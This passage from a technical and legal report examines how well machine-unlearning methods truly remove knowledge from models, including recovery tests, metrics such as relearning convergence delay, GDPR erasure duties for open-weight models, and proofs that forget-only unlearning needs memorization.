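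The critique of scoring is stronger, because the scoring method can change the result. A tester can list four options and see which letter the model gives the highest probability, or leave the options out and compare the average log-probability per token of each answer's text. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored by letter, but not when they scored by text, especially after unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO). With the optimized string, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Tests can also miss knowledge that is still in the model. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who doesn't know that format may see too little recovery.

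Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will use the model. They want testers to declare a limit on the information a test can add and to report results in several formats. They also recommend memorization tests, such as dividing the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write it. If the prompt is much shorter than the passage, most of the text must have come from the weights, but failing to find such a prompt is inconclusive.

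The criticism applies fully to a test with no control, but not to every recovery result. Siddiqui and colleagues compared their classifiers with a retrained one, whose accuracy on the forgotten pictures barely changed. Some recoveries also use too little data to have taught the model the answers. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a result in which training on five retained examples, too few to contain hundreds of answers, raised Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. The objection still has some force because nobody has a Zephyr that never learned biology, so we don't know how much of such a rise comes from better test-taking.

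### Does a right answer mean recovered knowledge?

Fine-tuning on school mathematics is a good way to test whether a model recovers unlearned biology knowledge, because the training data contains no biology that could reteach it. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned six published unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows each version's percentage accuracy on biology questions before and after fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on the same questions.

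| Unlearning method | WMDP biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP (trained to say it doesn't know) | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

Biology accuracy rose for all six methods. With gradient difference, general knowledge rose even more, so the fine-tuning may simply have repaired a broken model. General repair doesn't readily explain the rise for the other five methods. The result for ILU is disappointing because its training penalty usually uses GSM8K itself.

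The written answers were weaker than the scores. Both NPO models produced incoherent text, so their scores may have risen only because they favoured a different answer letter. The researcher also read explanations from the two RMU models after a different intervention, which removed one direction from their internal activity. Only 40% of the recovered answers in one model and 47% in the other came with reasoning that supported them. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

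For comparison, the researcher read answers that had been right all along, and 63% and 60% of those had sound reasoning. Much of the incoherence was therefore damage from unlearning, not a sign that the recovered answers were lucky guesses. The samples were small, but they suggest that multiple-choice accuracy overstates how much useful knowledge a user could get back. Some knowledge did return, since a rise of 41 points after RMU is far too large for chance.

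### Invented facts and pretrained knowledge

Invented facts make it easy to compare an unlearned model with one that was never taught them, but models tend to forget them faster than knowledge from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, the October 2026 study of models that handle images and text, tests nine unlearning methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. For comparison, the researchers also taught the models 80 invented people and landmarks. The unlearning method NPO made performance on these collapse within one pass through the data.

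One explanation is that fine-tuning adds a change Δ to the weights, and subtracting Δ removes the new facts at no cost to anything older. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier model to go back to. The paper derives a minimum cost to other knowledge:

$$\text{cost}\ge\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here γ is how far the score on the forgotten concept must fall, and K is the most it can fall per unit of change in the weights, so the weights must move by at least γ/K. The number μ sets how quickly other knowledge degrades as the weights move, and ε₀ limits how much that knowledge could improve at first. The proof assumes that moving the weights in any direction carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The researchers call this a strong assumption. It comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the measured difference is better evidence than the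 proof.

The tester's other choices, such as the learning rate and the form of the questions, could also change the conclusion. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat gradient ascent with a KL penalty, but at five times that rate, gradient ascent with the penalty did better. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B no longer recognized the landmark in a photograph but still knew about it. Its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 2.5% on multiple-choice questions with a picture of the landmark, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% on questions that gave its name.

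The study didn't test whether removed facts could be recovered later. It leaves testers with a conflict over which facts to use, because invented facts allow a proper control, but most deletion requests will concern things the model learned in pretraining. The safest course is to test both kinds and report the results separately.

### Four measures of recovery

Most papers report a **final score**, the accuracy after a fixed amount of relearning. This score is easy to understand, but it depends on when the tester stops, since even a retrained model will eventually learn the material. The gain in accuracy during relearning is hard to compare between methods, because a model that forgot little has little to regain. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues saved the model after every pass of unlearning, ran the held-out-facts test on each copy, and compared copies that had forgotten equally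 well.

Counting the **steps to recovery** measures how much training a model needs to relearn what was removed, but the result depends on the score the tester counts as recovery. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* avoids that choice by plotting the whole relearning curve beside a retrained model's. Models unlearned with its method regained forgotten answers more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but did not match the retrained model.

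**Relearning convergence delay**, which Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose, turns such a curve into one number:

$$\text{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}(E_t-E^*)$$

E_t is the error on the forget set after t relearning steps, E* is the error of a model fully trained on that set, and K is the number of steps. The delay is the sum of E_t − E* over those steps. Suppose E* is 0.1. A model with errors of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a delay of 0.8, while one with errors of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 has a delay of 1.6. Both models start and end with the same error, but the second relearned the set more slowly.

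The measured delay depends on both how fast the model relearns and how high its error starts. If the excess error shrinks by the same fraction at every step, doubling it at the start doubles the delay. A developer who uses the loss as the error could therefore improve the result by raising the loss, without removing anything. The measure also depends on the training algorithm. On image classifiers, methods kept much the same ranking across learning rates. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, Tran and Woo had to use an algorithm called Adam, and adding both parts of their own technique lowered the delay from 538 to 517 with one base method and from 530 to 507 with another, which means those models relearned faster. The experiments did not include language models.

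These measures usually average over the forget set, but Ilona Varga cares about one record. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines **sample-level completeness** for each training example as 1 − s, where s is a membership score. The score is 1 if the model still responds as if fitted to the example, and 0 if it responds using only what it can generalize from other data. A deleted example with s above 0 is under-unlearned, and a retained one with s below 1 is over-unlearned.

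To estimate s, the tester needs the original model and a "shadow" model trained without the example. The method converts each model's probability p for the right answer to −log(−log p), which spreads out values near 1, and finds where the unlearned model lies between the other two. Suppose the original gives Szeged a probability of 0.90, the shadow 0.05 and the unlearned model 0.30. The converted values are 2.25, −1.10 and −0.19. The unlearned model is 27% of the way from the shadow to the original, so completeness is roughly 0.73. (The full method combines many points along the line and allows for variation between models.)

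This calculation finds individual failures that an average would hide, but it measures only current behaviour. A model that merely suppresses "Szeged", to a probability of one in a billion, would look fully unlearned. Repeating the calculation after fine-tuning the model and rounding its weights would give better evidence of whether the unlearning lasts.

Each measure also needs a reliable way to score answers. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of facts and 30 without, then checked which metrics could distinguish the two groups. Extraction strength, which records how little of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes it, ranked a model that knew the facts above one that didn't 92% of the time. A common measure of word overlap was right 79% of the time. Metrics that estimate whether a text was in the training data were right 81% to 93% of the time, but they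 were unstable under 4-bit rounding. Their stability scores were 0.48 to 0.61, where 1 is best, compared with 0.95 for extraction strength.

### Reading a table of results

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 invented facts and then tries four unlearning methods. A tester retrains each model on 800 of the facts and writes four-choice questions about the other 200. Every model goes through the same 12 relearning runs, and the table gives its highest score on those questions. The last column shows accuracy on an unrelated task after separate fine-tuning. All figures in the table are invented percentages.

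| Model | At release | After 4-bit rounding | After relearning | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 | 86 | 90 | 85 |
| Never taught | 26 | 25 | 33 | 84 |
| Method A | 27 | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Method B | 25 | 25 | 26 | 41 |
| Method C | 28 | 27 | 36 | 83 |
| Method D | 9 | 11 | 34 | 84 |

Method A only suppressed the facts. Rounding the model's weights raised its accuracy from 27% to 61%, and since rounding can't teach a model anything, the facts must still have been there. The never-taught model stayed at chance after the same rounding. After relearning, Method A's model scored 82%, compared with 90% for the original and 33% for the never-taught model, so it kept 86% (49 of 57 points) of the original's lead over the never-taught model.

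The model treated with Method B regained nothing, but it also learned the new task badly and didn't even gain the seven points that the never-taught model gained from practice. The test can't show whether Method B removed the facts, because the model had lost much of its ability to learn.

Method C appears to have removed the facts, since its model scored only three points above the control. But with 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about nine points, so the true gap could be as large as 12 points. Retaining a fact raises the chance of a correct answer from 33% to 100%, so a 12-point gap would mean that the model retained about 18% of the facts. The tester would need roughly 2,000 questions to cut the margin to three points.

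Method D matched the control after relearning, so the attempt to recover the facts failed. But at release the model chose the right answer only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model with no trace of the facts would be very unlikely to score that far below chance. The weights therefore still held information about the facts, although none of the 12 runs turned it into correct answers.

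The same could be true of C, even without a suspiciously low score as a sign. A tester can show that knowledge survived by finding one procedure that recovers it, but showing that it was removed means ruling out every procedure, including those nobody has tried, and only a formal guarantee could do that. The tester can say only that, after this amount of relearning in these 12 settings, C regained no more than a never-taught model, give or take nine points. That finding applies to facts taught by fine-tuning, and the multimodal results are a reason not to assume the same for pretrained knowledge.

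## Deletion duties once others hold the weights

Suppose Ilona Varga's request arrives six months after the model's release. By then the clinic has fine-tuned the model on its letters, and a stranger has merged the clinic's version with another model, rounded the merged weights to 4 bits and uploaded the result under a new name. All these copies may still hold her birthplace.

### What the developer can and cannot do

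The developer can delete Varga's page from its training data, either retrain the model or run an unlearning method, and publish the result as a new version. It can withdraw the old version and ask the hosting site to take down copies it knows about. If the clinic gave its name when it downloaded the model, the developer can write to it. The developer can post a notice for everyone else on the model's page.

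The developer cannot recall the copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that this is true of open-weight models in general. Removing a file from the main hosting sites makes it harder for casual users to find, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or upload it elsewhere. The clinic has a reason not to switch to the new version, because it would have to repeat its fine-tuning. The developer may never learn that the stranger's merge exists.

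### The duties to erase and to inform

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can require a controller, the organization that decides why and how to use their data, to erase those data on certain grounds. These include withdrawn consent, a successful objection to the use, and use that was unlawful from the start. The developer doesn't have to grant requests that fall under an exception, such as the one for freedom of expression.

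If a controller has made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants copies erased. Article 19 separately requires controllers to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Varga asks who the recipients are, the developer has to tell her.

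These duties require the developer to inform others, but don't make it responsible for erasing the clinic's copy. If the clinic is itself a controller, Varga can send it her own request. Neither article mentions AI models. For open weights, they probably require the developer to write to the clinic and publish a notice, but not to search for every anonymous downloader.

Notifying downloaders could also spread the information Varga wants removed. If the developer told every downloader exactly what to delete, they would all learn where she was born. The developer could publish the new version without explanation, but comparing it with the old one might still reveal what changed.

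### When a model contains personal data

These duties apply to the weights only if the weights contain personal data. The EU's national data protection authorities had no common position on whether they do, so the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, to settle the question. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. The opinion gives general guidance and does not rule on any particular model.

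A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice is designed to reproduce information about that person, so it can't be anonymous. For other models, the EDPB says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though nobody could find it there as a separate record. Such a model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model or get it by asking the model questions, even by accident.

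Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the time and money these would take. A model that only a company's employees can reach may need less testing than one that anyone can download. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The developer carries the burden of proof, and if it has not documented effective steps to make the model anonymous, an authority may find that it has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

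Technological developments also count, so the answer for a given set of weights could presumably change when someone finds a better way to recover unlearned text.

### If the original training was unlawful

An authority that finds that a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a remedy that authorities can consider first.

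The clinic would not automatically be breaking the law by using such a model, but it is responsible for its own use. If the weights still hold personal data, the EDPB expects a later user to have checked appropriately how the developer obtained that data. For example, the clinic should find out whether the data came from a security breach and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement. Authorities will expect a more thorough check when the clinic's use carries more risk for the people in the data. The EDPB also says that Article 19 may require the developer to notify the clinic of an erasure, depending on the circumstances.

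If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running the model, and the earlier violation should not affect later users. Successful unlearning could therefore have this effect for everyone downstream. This gives the developer a strong incentive to claim that unlearning succeeded, but the developer can't rely on merely asserting that the model is anonymous.

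### Whether suppression can count as erasure

The EDPB lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the additional safeguards a developer may offer when it relies on legitimate interest, a legal ground for using data without consent. It does not settle whether suppression satisfies Article 17.

A developer could argue that the legal test concerns reasonable means and does not require proof that nothing remains. If its hosted model never gives Varga's birthplace and users can't reach the weights, she may be about as well protected in practice as if the model no longer contained the fact. But the developer still holds the weights, and the EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to a model as well as its answers.

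The argument for suppression is much weaker for published weights. In the Harry Potter experiments, ordinary 4-bit rounding restored most of the text in some unlearned models, and it would be hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to round a model. A developer whose only evidence is that the model did not output Varga's data on release day has probably not shown that the data are gone. But no authority has said how much recovery is too much, and the EDPB has not put a number on an "insignificant" likelihood, whereas a formal guarantee specifies ε.

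### Changes under negotiation

The EU may soon write a limited form of suppression into the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the European Commission. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* acknowledges that a model may sometimes retain personal data. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the proposal would let developers keep any remaining sensitive data, such as health records, if removing it would take disproportionate effort.

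The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their own position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, that position requires a company that finds sensitive data accidentally included in a training set to delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

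This rule comes close to accepting suppression where erasure fails, but only for a narrow class of data. It would not cover Varga's birthplace, though it could cover a diagnosis mentioned on the same page. It also suits a hosted model much better than a published one, because publishing the weights gives third parties whatever the weights contain. A developer that relied on the rule arguably could not release the weights, and if it had already released them, it could not comply for the copies in circulation.

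The Council would also guarantee a right to object to any use of personal data in AI, whatever the legal ground. A successful objection is a ground for erasure, so developers might receive more requests like Varga's. The definition of personal data would not change, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the EDPB's test for models would presumably still apply.

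None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and the Parliament, Council and Commission must then agree on a text. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* record that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor asked in February 2026 for a clearer limit on the exception for sensitive data.

### Deleting with only the weights and the request

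If the clinic wants to comply, it can delete its copy, or download the developer's new version and repeat the fine-tuning, since it still has its letters. The stranger who made the merge would need new versions of both parent models. It would be much simpler if either of them could use the weights they already have and Varga's page to compute what the model would have been without that page.

In *forget-only* unlearning, a method receives the trained model and the examples to delete, but no other training data, records or statistics. Its output must be close to what retraining without those examples would have produced. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that for some learning methods, no unlearning method can do this reliably.

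A simple example is a learner that sorts numbers into low and high, and stores only the smallest number labelled high. One training set labels 3, 5 and 9 as high, and another labels 3, 8 and 9 as high. Both produce the same model, which stores only 3. If someone deletes the 3 from the training data, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. A person who has only the model and the request to delete 3 can't tell which answer is right.

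Random choices don't solve the problem. To exclude useless methods, Radić and colleagues also require that unlearning leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Let u be the small probability that it fails to do so, and for simplicity take the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 0. The method sees the same input in both cases, so its output follows the same distribution in both. It can't return 5 and 8 at once, so it must miss at least one of them with probability ½ or more. The reference procedure misses that same target with probability at most u. The definition allows these probabilities to differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives

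$$\tfrac12\le e^{\varepsilon}u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\log\frac{1}{2u}$$

With u = 0.001, ε must be at least 6.2, which is too large for a useful guarantee in the earlier "Szeged" example. This calculation is the strictest case of the paper's theorem, which uses Rényi divergence, a more flexible measure of how much two distributions differ. The theorem also covers datasets whose trained models are only nearly the same.

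A hard-margin support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. For this classifier, the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no single finite ε works for every dataset, even when someone deletes only one example.

Yu and colleagues' theorem covers only gradient methods, but this result applies to every forget-only method, because the holder lacks information that no amount of computation can supply.

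A learner that stored its whole training set in the model would avoid the problem, since anyone could then look up the next number. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much information about the data a model must keep. Suppose 1,000 training examples come from 1,024,000 possible values. For the datasets in their proof, the ordinary threshold learner keeps log₂(1,024,000/1,000) = 10 bits of information about the data. To support exact deletion of up to 100 examples, the model must keep at least 1,000 bits, 100 times as much.

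In ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear formula, the fitted coefficients are all zero for every dataset in one family, so they contain no information about which of these datasets produced them. Exact deletion of single examples would still require about 0.2 bits of memory per training example.

Varga's page could raise a similar ambiguity. A model retrained without the page would still give her birthplace if a second page mentioned it, and the clinic can't tell from the weights whether one did. The clinic could train the model never to output "Szeged", which might satisfy Varga but would not match the result of retraining if there was a second page.

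Nobody has proved that language models face this limit. The proofs cover threshold learners, medians, linear classifiers and a few other simple methods, and they concern guarantees that must hold for every dataset and every request, so a particular deletion could still succeed. Language models also memorize much of their training data, and two training sets that differ by a page would rarely produce identical weights. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use the memorized data to work out the right result.

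A developer could try to help later holders by storing extra information in the model or sending it with the model. For an open model, though, this would give everyone who downloads it more information about the training data, possibly including other people's personal data. If the developer publishes a new version, the clinic's safest course is still to start again from that.
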